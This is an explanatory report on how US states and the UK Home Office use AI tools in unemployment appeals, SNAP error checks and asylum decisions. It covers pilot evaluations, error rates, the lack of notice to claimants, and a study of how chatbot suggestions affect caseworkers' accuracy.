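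It also depends on how carefully referees read. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants at these hearings, argued that the promised savings are possible only if the review is "very cursory". Stanfield answered that referees attended the hearing and know what to look for. This gives them an advantage over a reviewer who sees only a summary, but a hearing can last five hours, and nobody can check that much testimony in three minutes. DETR now describes a longer review, which is more believable but saves less time.

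### Consent, notice and results

The tool's main critics have been two state senators. Dina Neal objects that Nevada is contracting away citizens' rights without their knowledge or consent, since claimants do not have to agree before their appeal goes through the tool. Skip Daly fears that staff will grow comfortable with the tool and stop checking its output. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, adds that claimants cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether DETR will tell them the tool is being used.

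Asking for consent might not protect claimants much, because someone who is behind on the rent will probably agree to whichever option sounds fastest. Telling claimants that a model was used would be more useful. For example, a worker who knew that a model had drafted her ruling would have a reason to check whether it mentioned her doctor's note. Neal sponsored a bill on state oversight of AI that failed in 2025, and plans to introduce one again in 2027.

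The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) planned to start using the tool within weeks of March 2026, and Driscoll's piece that spring describes it as in operation. DETR does not appear to have published any accuracy figures from live appeals since then. Its most impressive claims come from *Transforming Public Service*, its entry for a 2025 award, which reported that decisions took up to 75% less time and were significantly more consistent. Route Fifty's article of May 2025 also presented the tool as already in use. But DETR was still testing it on old appeals in early 2026, so these claims are poor evidence of how it performs on live ones. More useful evidence would be how often referees change a draft, and how often higher bodies overturn the rulings compared with before.

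### Why states want fewer SNAP errors

States are using AI, largely for financial reasons, to look for mistakes in SNAP cases that caseworkers have prepared. The payment error rate is the share of benefit money that a state pays above or below what households should have received. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026).

States estimate their SNAP payment error rates from samples of cases. Nevada's reviewers check about 160 cases a month and count an error when a benefit is at least $50 too high or too low, according to The Nevada Independent's *Despite low error rate, Nevada may still need to pay millions* (2026). Federal staff then recheck about half of each state's reviewed cases, according to the State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate*. Most errors are not fraud. Kelly Cantrelle, who oversees SNAP in Nevada,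 listed unverified housing costs, changes in income and caseworkers' clerical mistakes as the most common causes.

The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay a share from October 2027.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
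|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

Lieb (2026) reports in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* that nine states had error rates low enough in 2025 to be sure of paying nothing at first under the SNAP cost shift. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, notes that Congress gave states with particularly high rates up to two extra years before they have to pay.

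Because the share rises in steps, a small change in the error rate can greatly increase what a state owes. Nevada's rate of 6.22% would cost it about $44 million a year, but it would owe nothing at 5.9%. Michigan, at 9.89%, could owe around $300 million, according to McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, and about 50% more if its rate rose above 10%. States can choose between their 2025 and 2026 rates for the first bill, so they had until the end of September 2026 to lower their rates.

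### Software that flags SNAP cases

Rebecca Plevin investigated the states' new tools for Proof News, a nonprofit news organisation, in November 2026. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that she found states spending millions of dollars on untested systems. The tools differ a good deal in how they work.

| State | Kind of software | Reported cost | Reported progress |
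|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Probably a language model, combined with fixed rules | – | 17,500 reviews in three months |
| Nevada | Machine-learning risk scores; not a language model | About $1 million | $130,000 in monthly overpayments found |
| West Virginia | The same product as Nevada | Nearly $900,000 | Full operation expected by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning, type not specified | $4 million | Funding approved |

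Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), looks for discrepancies in a case before the state approves it. It runs on Vertex AI, the same Google service as Nevada's appeals tool, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Vertex AI hosts language models and other kinds of machine learning, but officials say MiCARA helps staff read cases line by line, which suggests that it uses a language model. Michigan says it doesn't use "public-facing" generative AI, which doesn't rule out a private version. A separate tool copies figures from scanned payslips, and the state has used that kind of software for years.

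David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that about 1,500 case reads had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026). That is about $100 a case. Blake links the same sum to all 17,500 reviews, which would make it less than $9 a case. Both accounts describe potential errors, and Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

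Without that number, nobody can tell how much trouble the tool causes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases contain an error, and a tool catches 80 of them but also flags one in ten of the 900 correct cases. It would produce 170 flags, and more than half of them (90) would be false. Each false flag takes up a caseworker's time and may delay a correct payment.

Nevada's product, made by the software company SAS, scores every active case each month for the likelihood of an error and the money at risk, so that staff can check the riskiest cases first. SAS reports that caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments using results from the first two months. That is about 0.18% of the more than $70 million the programme pays out each month in Nevada, and the state has to lower its error rate by just over 0.22 percentage points to avoid the $44 million bill. If the overpayments are typical and the state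 corrects them, the tool could save Nevada many times what it costs.

The SAS score contains no text, so it cannot include a made-up reason for refusing somebody. It can still send caseworkers to the wrong households, and they may not know from the score alone what to look for. A language model such as the one MiCARA probably uses could point out the payslip that conflicts with the form. Caseworkers could check that more easily than a score, but the model could also misread the payslip.

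Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions. A memorandum from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2025) requires states to get approval before they use AI in SNAP. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has requested records showing whether Michigan got approval (*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). In Florida, seven members of Congress have questioned the use of a "relatively unproven technology".

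### How cutting errors can delay or deny benefits

The payment error rate leaves out people who receive nothing. If a household is entitled to $300 a month and the state pays $400 or $200, the $100 difference counts as an error. But if the state wrongly rejects the household's application, the lost $300 does not count. Officials measure wrongful rejections separately, and those rejections do not increase the state's bill.

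A software flag can lower the payment error rate without leading to a correct decision. For example, a cleaner paid in cash may declare an income that does not match an old wage record. The software flags the difference, and the caseworker asks for a letter from her employer. If the employer won't write one, the state closes the application for lack of documents, even though nobody wanted to refuse her and a person was involved at every step. Closing the case removes any risk of a payment error, but she may have been eligible.

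Nevada had already tightened its checks before it bought the software. It used to accept an applicant's word on rent and mortgage payments so that benefits would arrive faster. In June 2025 it began to require a lease, mortgage statement or utility bill, and it now interviews people at every application and renewal. Cantrelle called the old approach a risk the state "took knowingly". Food bank staff told The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will pay $19M more for SNAP this year*, 2026) that contract and gig workers have particular trouble with documents.

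Lost paperwork was a large problem before these tools existed. A study by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East covers about a decade of one state's records. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* (2026), the state denied nearly two in three new applications. It denied 35% of all new applications and 32% of renewals on procedural grounds, meaning that the applicant did not complete the process. Some of these people would not have qualified, or gave up because they had found work, so the study does not show that a third of applicants were wrongly refused. But people with no earnings, who were very likely still eligible, had equally high rates of procedural denial at renewal.

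The harm from AI flags is so far unproven. Nevada says its tool has caused no erroneous denials or delays. The number of people on SNAP fell by about 10% nationally and 15% in Nevada between July 2025 and March 2026, but Nevada's new systems only started in March and April 2026. New work requirements and narrower rules for noncitizens account for much more of the decline than those systems do.

Checking a case before payment can also help the household. Households have to repay overpayments, so an early correction can prevent a debt, and the same check could find underpayments. SAS's announcement gives a total only for overpayments. To judge whether its tool is fair, a state would also count the underpayments the tool finds, the days it adds to each flagged case, and the flagged households that drop out and later turn out to be eligible. The new law gives states little financial reason to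 track these delays and dropouts.

### Medicaid and work requirements

The same pressures are reaching Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. By January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to prove that they work or do other approved activities for 80 hours a month, or that they are exempt, and states will have to check their eligibility every six months instead of once a year. Some states are giving parts of this work to AI, and others are introducing chatbots to answer questions about eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

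In the SNAP study, the state denied 65% of applications when work requirements were in force and 60% when it had waived them. Procedural denials accounted for the entire difference. A language model that read payslips, recognised an exemption in a doctor's letter and told people what was missing could reduce these denials, but one that only looked for discrepancies would probably increase them. Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, suggests trying new systems in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. Such drops would reveal people whom the payment error rate does not count.

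### Turning policy into program code

Nevada's appeals tool runs a language model on every case. A state could instead use a model once, to translate its written policy into an ordinary computer program. Policy experts and programmers would check the program, and the state would then run it on every case without the model. This would bring back the consistency and readable rules of older software.

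In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), Kennan, Singh and colleagues at Georgetown University tested how close language models were to doing this. They ran four experiments on SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The first two experiments tested whether models could explain the rules. When chatbots answered from memory or the web, two reviewers rated their answers about 4 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness. When GPT-4o had the official manuals, its SNAP answers were accurate, with state averages between 4.2 and 4.8, but much less complete, with averages from 1.7 in Georgia to 3.2 in California. When asked who qualifies for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o listed being aged 53 to 59 and volunteering for a work programme, apparently mistaking part of the work rules for the full eligibility rules.

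In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template the researchers had written, with blanks for items such as the income limit for each household size. Without the manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right in any of the three states tested. With retrieval from the manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. In one of the few failures, it stated how long Georgia approves benefits before a renewal even though the collection of documents did not contain the answer.

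The last experiment asked for a working program to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. Kennan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant policy text and tried three methods:

- A short request produced a program that crashed in some cases, because it relied on the applicant's school status but never asked for it.
- Detailed instructions produced the best program, though it was only partly correct and had limits written into the code that would be awkward to update.
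- Working in stages, from a summary to an outline in plain language to the final code, produced a program that did not run. Each stage lost details that the next one needed.

The lost details are more worrying than the crashes, which people notice. Georgia's policy generally requires people aged 51 to 59 to register, but exempts those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The summary left out these exemptions. The outline made the opposite mistake elsewhere, exempting every carer regardless of whom they cared for. If a program runs without crashing but wrongly requires a medically unfit 55-year-old to register, the error could go unnoticed for months and would affect everyone in the same position.

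The standard protection is a set of test cases with known answers, written by people who know the policy. For this rule, the cases would include a healthy 55-year-old, one with a medical certificate, one caring for a five-year-old and one caring for a seven-year-old. The Georgetown team had no such set and judged the programs by hand. It also used models that are now old. Current models write far more reliable code and would probably avoid the crashes, but a missing exemption could still go unnoticed if nobody tests for it.

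Ordinary code does not guarantee fairness, as MiDAS and Robodebt showed. Publishing the code would let outsiders find faulty rules sooner, but Kennan and colleagues report that no US government agency makes its eligibility code open source.

The method also suits some decisions better than others. A program can work out whether a household's income is below the limit, but it cannot decide whether the warehouse worker was too ill to come in, or whether missing three shifts after a warning was misconduct. Nevada's referees would therefore still have to hear her appeal.

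## How are language models used in decisions on asylum?

The UK Home Office (the interior ministry) uses two language-model tools on asylum claims, one to summarise interviews and one to search country information. Unlike Nevada's appeals tool, neither drafts decisions. A decision-maker who uses both can therefore read a model's version of what the claimant said and judge it against a model's version of the country evidence.

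The Home Office has publicly described the technology only as a large language model. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but much of what the public has learned about the tools since their launch comes from its requests for documents. According to its earlier paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), Methods Analytics developed the tools with the department. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the error rates below are for a model now well behind the best ones.

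### What the two tools do

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The model extracts the main points into a short document, which the decision-maker can use to get to know the case or return to it after a gap. In the pilot version, the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left these references out to keep the system simple, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). If a summary mentions one arrest and the decision-maker remembers two, she has to search the whole transcript to find out which is right.

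The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt (its instructions to the model), so outsiders cannot tell whether the model is instructed to list every incident of harm or only the most serious ones.

The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chatbot for officials. It searches the department's country policy notes and its answers to earlier requests for country information, then summarises the relevant parts with references. For example, a decision-maker might ask whether the police in a certain country protect women who refuse a forced marriage. The country note might explain that they usually do in the capital but seldom do elsewhere. A summary that mentioned only the capital would support refusing asylum to a woman from a village. The notes themselves condense reports by other bodies, which the tool then condenses further. As a safeguard, the department requires decision-makers to open the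 full note before relying on the summary.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. Some staff used the tool and others worked as usual, and both groups logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
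| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Some users reported saving very little, because they still had to find each point in the transcript themselves. With the search tool, decision-makers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The Home Office does not explain how it divided staff between the groups, so one group may have had faster workers.

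The survey on interview summaries had few responses. After the first phase, 43% of users replied. After the second, only 13% did (six people), so the department left that survey out. The department reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but this is six of 26 respondents, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 42%. Most respondents (77%) said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

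Users of the search tool were more likely to reply. Among respondents, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, but only 54% wanted to keep using it. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly.

### Why the pilots could not show that decisions were unaffected

The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse. It checked the quality of a small selection of cases, called a dip sample, and found that a similar proportion of decisions passed with and without each tool. In the decisions made using interview summaries, none of the faults it found seemed to come from the tool.

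However, technical specialists read every interview summary before a decision-maker could see it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The finding on quality therefore applies only to summaries that specialists had approved. The pilot did not test what happens when a decision-maker receives an inaccurate or incomplete summary, which is the main danger in ordinary use.

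The pilot was also too small to detect moderate harm. The Home Office does not give the size of the dip sample, but the two groups logged only 429 cases in total. If about half of the decisions were satisfactory, as in the department generally at that time, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups, even if specialists had checked every case. So a fall in the share of satisfactory decisions from 50% to 42% could easily have gone unnoticed.

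The Home Office checked for overreliance by interviewing 11 users of the summaries, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because someone misled by an omission would not know. The Home Office itself acknowledged many of these limits, including the small numbers and the self-reported times. It recommended fixing known faults before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely afterwards and then carrying out a larger evaluation.

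### The rollouts and the department's defence

All asylum decision-makers had access to the search tool by July 2025. The minister then responsible for asylum told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that the summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. In another answer on the same day, Norris said the tool was not yet operational, perhaps because officials had drafted that answer earlier.

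The department's main defence is that a person still makes every decision. Norris told Parliament that it is "not possible" for decision-makers to decide a claim with the summary tool, and that they must read all the evidence and case notes first. Routine quality checks ask whether the decision-maker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. Ministers and officials have also made these points:

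- The Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce reviewed and agreed the methods used in the pilots (Norris).
- Caseworkers had "comprehensive training" on the search tool before its launch, and all Home Office staff had to take a general course called "AI for all" in 2025. There is no standard operating procedure for the search tool (Norris).
- The department logs every question put to the tools and can audit them. Decision-makers can report faults to a dedicated inbox (Norris).
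- The department was updating its equality assessments in April 2026 and intended to publish them after the summary tool's launch. It had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessments (Tapp (2026), in *Asylum*).

Critics doubt that these measures would catch a bad summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, object that nobody requires decision-makers to check a tool's output against the original source. A decision-maker who reads the whole transcript could check the summary against it, but the routine quality check covers only whether they read every document, not whether they compare the two line by line.

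The time savings are also hard to explain if decision-makers still read the full transcripts. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), the academic Sam Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing transcripts. He argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the case, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and a decision-maker who conducted the interview may need only a reminder. But cutting the time by a third probably means that some people skimmed or skipped pages, and so could have missed facts that the summary left out.

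### What the department found when it checked 203 summaries

Since the rollout, Home Office specialists have checked a sample of the live summaries. An investigation by Open Rights Group and two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy of Labour and Carla Denyer of the Green Party, made the results public. Over six months, they used 11 parliamentary questions, two ministerial letters and ten freedom of information requests. The department refused five of the freedom of information requests because of cost, according to Illingworth, who read one of the disclosures.

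Of 203 summaries checked between April and July 2026, 139 passed, 45 failed and 19 have no published result. A second review, which covers summaries that fail or that a specialist flags, may explain some of the 19. It covered 56 summaries, of which 30 failed. If the 56 included all 45 original failures, specialists must have flagged the other 11, which could be among the 19. At least eight would still be unexplained.

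The failure rate at the first review was 45 out of 203, or 22.2%. The standard error is √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203), or about 2.9 percentage points. A standard 95% interval allows for chance by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, giving roughly 16% to 28%. The missing 19 add more uncertainty. Leaving them out of the total raises the rate to 24.5%, and counting them all as failures raises it to 31.5%.

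If the second review corrected mistakes in the first, the better figure is 30 out of 203, or 14.8%, with a range of about 10% to 20%. Open Rights Group reports both rates and notes that the exact procedure for failing a summary is unclear, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. All these ranges assume that the specialists chose summaries at random. If they concentrated on cases that looked troublesome, the true failure rate would be lower.

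### How small was the sample?

Open Rights Group says the 203 summaries were just 0.3% of those generated between April and July. This figure is an estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed the total. Illingworth explains that it is based on the department's average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months.

That estimate is probably much too high. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* counts 160,077 asylum outcomes in the UK in 2025. Excluding withdrawn claims and administrative outcomes leaves about 135,000, or some 11,300 a month. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that, by Open Rights Group's own analysis, monthly decisions have since fallen by about 42%, which would leave around 6,500. The summary tool also started only at the end of April. If it produced one summary per decision for three months, the total would be about 20,000, and the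 specialists would have checked around 1% of them.

A random sample of 203 gives almost the same margin of error whether the total is 20,000 or 70,000, so the share sampled matters little. The department would need a much larger sample to compare nationalities or types of claim.

At 6,500 decisions a month and a failure rate of 15% to 22%, roughly 1,000 to 1,400 claimants a month would have a summary that the department's own specialists would fail. Many of those summaries may do no harm, because the decision-maker reads the transcript or the fault concerns a minor point. Nobody has published a count of decisions that went wrong because of a faulty summary.

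### An omission alone does not fail a summary

The specialists score summaries on five criteria, but only two can cause a summary to fail. A summary fails if the specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. A third criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but Illingworth found that a low relevance score does not make a summary fail.

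A summary that accurately reports the first of a claimant's two arrests but leaves out the second should score well for consistency. A specialist may well find it useful too, because it gives the decision-maker a fair idea of the case. The summary would then pass, even if it scored badly for relevance. A specialist could still decide that the omission makes the summary not useful and fail it, but the rules don't require this.

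This makes the live failure rate hard to compare with the 9% from the pilot. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In the live test, an omission is less likely to fail a summary, but an accurate summary can fail for not being useful. The cases also differ, because the pilot ran in two units and the live tool is available in all of them. The department may have changed the prompt between the pilot and the live test.

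The live rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, and Open Rights Group calls them significantly higher. However, the low end of the range after the second review is about 10%, so part of the gap could be due to chance or the different marking, and the figures do not prove that the tool has got worse. The stronger criticism is that bad summaries can now go straight to the decision-maker, whereas in the pilot an expert stopped them.

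### Other checks on live use

Decision-makers sent seven reports in four months to the inbox for reporting bad summaries. By the estimates above, several thousand faulty summaries could have gone out in that time, so decision-makers probably reported very few of them. A busy official has little reason to report a poor summary when she can ignore it, and she cannot report an omission she hasn't noticed.

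The monthly quality check assesses whether the decision-maker considered the evidence but does not examine the summary. Alex Norris described the check this way in June, and his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed it in August, according to Illingworth. The department has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". An audit would be most useful at this stage, while the design is still easy to change.

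The search tool gets less checking. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the team that writes the country notes. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that Turley confirmed this testing had stopped by August. The notes change as country conditions change, so the tool's earlier results may not hold. Its errors also matter to more people than those in a single summary, because many claimants from the same country depend on the same note. If the tool regularly misses an exception in that note, all of them are at risk.

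### Claimants are not told

The department does not tell asylum claimants that a model has summarised their interview, and it did not tell them during the pilot. Norris stated that the department releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that AI had not changed this. Turley wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used".

A claimant may correct the record of the interview but cannot see the summary that a language model makes from it. A decision-maker who relies on the summary may not know what it left out, and the claimant, who would know immediately, cannot point it out. The department could argue that claimants have never seen officials' private notes, and that a summary is only a better kind of note. But an official who takes her own notes has at least read or heard the evidence they describe.

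Sending the claimant the summary along with the transcript would be a simple remedy, but many claimants would need an interpreter to check it, and some would dispute harmless differences in wording. An easier option would be to put transcript references in the summary and send it only to the claimant's lawyer. Illingworth believes that decision-makers still cannot trace a statement in a summary back to the transcript, but his evidence is the pilot evaluation, and the designers may have added references since.

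Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the department over the lawfulness of this secrecy.

### What the border inspector found

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined asylum casework between June and December 2025. The search tool reached every unit early in this period, and the summary tool's rollout came later. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) describes the use of AI as "in its infancy" and reports that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. Many staff did not know about the search tool, which managers blamed on the launch of Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, around the same time.

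The department does not allow staff to use Copilot for asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found evidence that some had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. Banning approved tools could lead some staff to use unapproved ones, which is a drawback because an approved tool leaves a log and has had some testing.

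In the inspectors' survey of July and August 2025, 252 decision-makers answered questions about AI. About 38% had used the search tool, 2% the summary tool and 15% some other AI tool, while 56% had used none. Of the 138 who gave an opinion on accuracy, 52% agreed that the tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, and 15% disagreed. Opinion was more divided on whether the tools made them more productive, with 40% agreeing and 28% disagreeing. These answers cover every AI tool the respondents had used, not just the search tool.

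The survey also casts doubt on Open Rights Group's statement that the Home Office uses both tools in every asylum decision. Every decision-maker may have access to the tools, but most had not used either in summer 2025. The share who have used them has probably risen since then.

### Staff turnover and weak decisions

Tuckett's wider findings raise more serious doubts about human review. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months, an annual turnover rate of 42.2%. The Home Office replied that turnover had been higher in 2021. Of the decision-makers surveyed, 44% had received no mentoring, and 84% thought senior managers put the quantity of their work before its quality.

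High staff turnover can increase reliance on summaries. A decision-maker who conducted the interview might remember a second arrest that the model left out. If she resigns before deciding the claim, her replacement has only the paperwork and will be tempted to start with the summary. The Home Office expects the search tool to be especially helpful to new staff, but they are also the least likely to notice when an answer about a country lacks an important exception.

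Decisions were often poor with or without AI. The department scores a sample of them from 1 (high quality) to 5 (a serious error and a probably wrong outcome), and wants at least 75% to score 1 or 2. Tuckett calculated these results for the year to October 2025:

| Result | Score | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 1 or 2 | 54% |
| Unsatisfactory, but probably the right outcome | 3 or 4 | 40% |
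| Unsatisfactory and probably wrong | 5 | 6% |

The Home Office's own analysis put the satisfactory share at 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Senior staff also rechecked some of the work of the technical specialists who assess decisions, and found only 38% of it satisfactory. The conclusion from the pilots that the AI tools had not affected quality was based on the same scoring system, so it depends on an unreliable measure.

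The department made mistakes in both granting and refusing asylum. In August and September 2025 it reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 were likely to be incorrect because they lacked enough evidence. Of the refusals it withdrew before an appeal hearing in 2024, 74% were wrong or partly flawed. Neither group is typical of all decisions, particularly the refusals, which the department had already chosen not to defend. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published* notes that the Home Office accepted all three of Tuckett's recommendations, including one to make quality a central aim alongside productivity.

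Some important facts are missed in the interview, before a model is involved, and even a perfect summary of that interview would leave them out. About four in five decision-makers thought that two hours was too short for a thorough interview. Inspectors read cases in which the interviewer had asked the claimant to keep answers short or had not explored important facts. Between October 2024 and June 2025, almost 18% of completed interviews required another one, compared with 2.1% at the 2021 inspection, when there was no time limit. The Home Office points out that it has allowed at least two and a half hours since November 2024.

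The time the tools save could be valuable if the department used it for longer interviews. The two pilots together suggest a saving of about an hour per case. At 6,500 decisions a month, that is the work of roughly 45 full-time staff, fewer than the number of decision-makers who left in an average month. Keeping experienced decision-makers would probably improve both speed and quality more than the tools would.

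The tools have not obviously increased output. According to Open Rights Group, monthly decisions since April 2026 were 42% lower than in the same months of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases also changed, so these figures do not show that the tools slowed anyone down, but they make it harder for ministers to present the savings from the pilots as an established result.

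### Older tools and other countries

News reports often group the two Home Office tools with other kinds of automation. The department is also using or testing AI to estimate the age of asylum seekers, help prioritise claims and search mobile phones, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*. An age estimate from a photograph can be badly wrong, but it does not retell the claimant's story, and a lawyer can challenge the number with other evidence of age.

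Unlike the two British tools, most of the best-known tools in several other countries classify, match or sort, and do not write text.

| Country | Tool | Language model that writes text? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Recognises a claimant's dialect from a recording | No |
| Netherlands | Searches earlier asylum files for similar accounts | No |
| Switzerland | Suggests a canton where a refugee is likely to find work | No |
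| Canada | Sorts visitor visa applications by complexity | No |
| United States | Looks for copied passages in asylum applications | No |
| United States | Plays the part of a refugee in interview training | Yes |

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees introduced dialect recognition in 2017 for claimants without identity papers. The claimant describes a picture over the telephone for about two minutes. The software compares the recording with samples of different dialects and gives a percentage for each likely match. A result that points to Egypt, for example, may lead the interviewer to question someone who claims to be Syrian. In the software's early years, the office put the error rate for Arabic dialects at around 15%. People who grew up in two countries, or who adapt their speech to an official, may be more likely to get a wrong result.

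Switzerland and Canada use their tools for decisions other than whether to grant refugee status. The Swiss project, which began as a trial in 2018, helps decide where people who are likely to stay will live. Canada's immigration department began using machine learning to sort visitor visa applications, also in 2018, but an independent tribunal, the Immigration and Refugee Board, decides refugee claims.

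The American search for copied passages comes closer to judging a claimant's honesty. It is meant to detect fraud, since an organised group may sell the same invented story to many people. But honest claimants can also share phrases because they used the same interpreter or lawyer, or because the same militia attacked their villages. An officer who receives a match still has to find out why the passages match.

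In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security tried a language model for a less risky purpose. It used the model to simulate a refugee so that trainee officers could practise interviewing. Any false details in the model's output were confined to the exercise and did not enter a claimant's file.

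## Do caseworkers decide better with a language model's help?

The UK Home Office, Nevada's employment department and several states that check SNAP cases with AI answer critics by saying that a person still decides. Having a person decide protects claimants only if that person decides well after seeing the tool's output. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. An agency needs to test its staff on cases with known right answers to find out how often they do either, and no agency described so far has published such a test.

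### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on SNAP, with 125 caseworkers recruited from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims, and had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP and was asked not to look anything up.

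The researchers made the questions hard on purpose by basing them on federal records of the mistakes that SNAP agencies make. They used GPT-4 to write the questions and had experienced SNAP auditors verify the answers. In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from their income, which they can do only if they are 60 or over or legally disabled.

A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, displayed gradually as if the chatbot were typing. The researchers had collected the suggestions from a model in advance, so they could choose how many wrong ones each caseworker saw. Some caseworkers got correct suggestions for all 45 questions, and others for as few as 24 (53%).

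Caseworkers without suggestions from a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Even suggestions that were only 53% to 73% accurate raised the average score to 57%. The score rose to 73% with suggestions that were 80% to 93% accurate, and to 76% with suggestions that were at least 96% accurate.

### When a chatbot does net harm

The effect of a suggestion depended on whether the caseworker could have answered correctly without it. Gosciak and colleagues graded the questions by how well the control group did on them. The table covers the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the accuracy above which a chatbot would do more good than harm.

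| Difficulty | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Suppose caseworkers answer 1,000 easy questions. Without help, they get 750 right. A chatbot that is 75% accurate gives them 750 correct suggestions and 250 wrong ones. They get about 640 questions right when the suggestion is correct and about 74 right when it is wrong. The total is roughly 715, or 35 fewer than without the chatbot. With a 90% accurate chatbot, they would get about 798 right, a gain of 48. On 1,000 hard questions, even the 75% accurate chatbot would raise the number of correct answers from 224 to about 541.

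A chatbot can therefore raise a caseworker's average score while making her less accurate on the easy questions, which she knows best. The chatbot that inspired the experiment, made by the software company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers took away the list of options. If it were no more than 76% accurate on easy questions, it would fall below the 81% threshold and do more harm than good on them. But it is probably more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones, and the threshold is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

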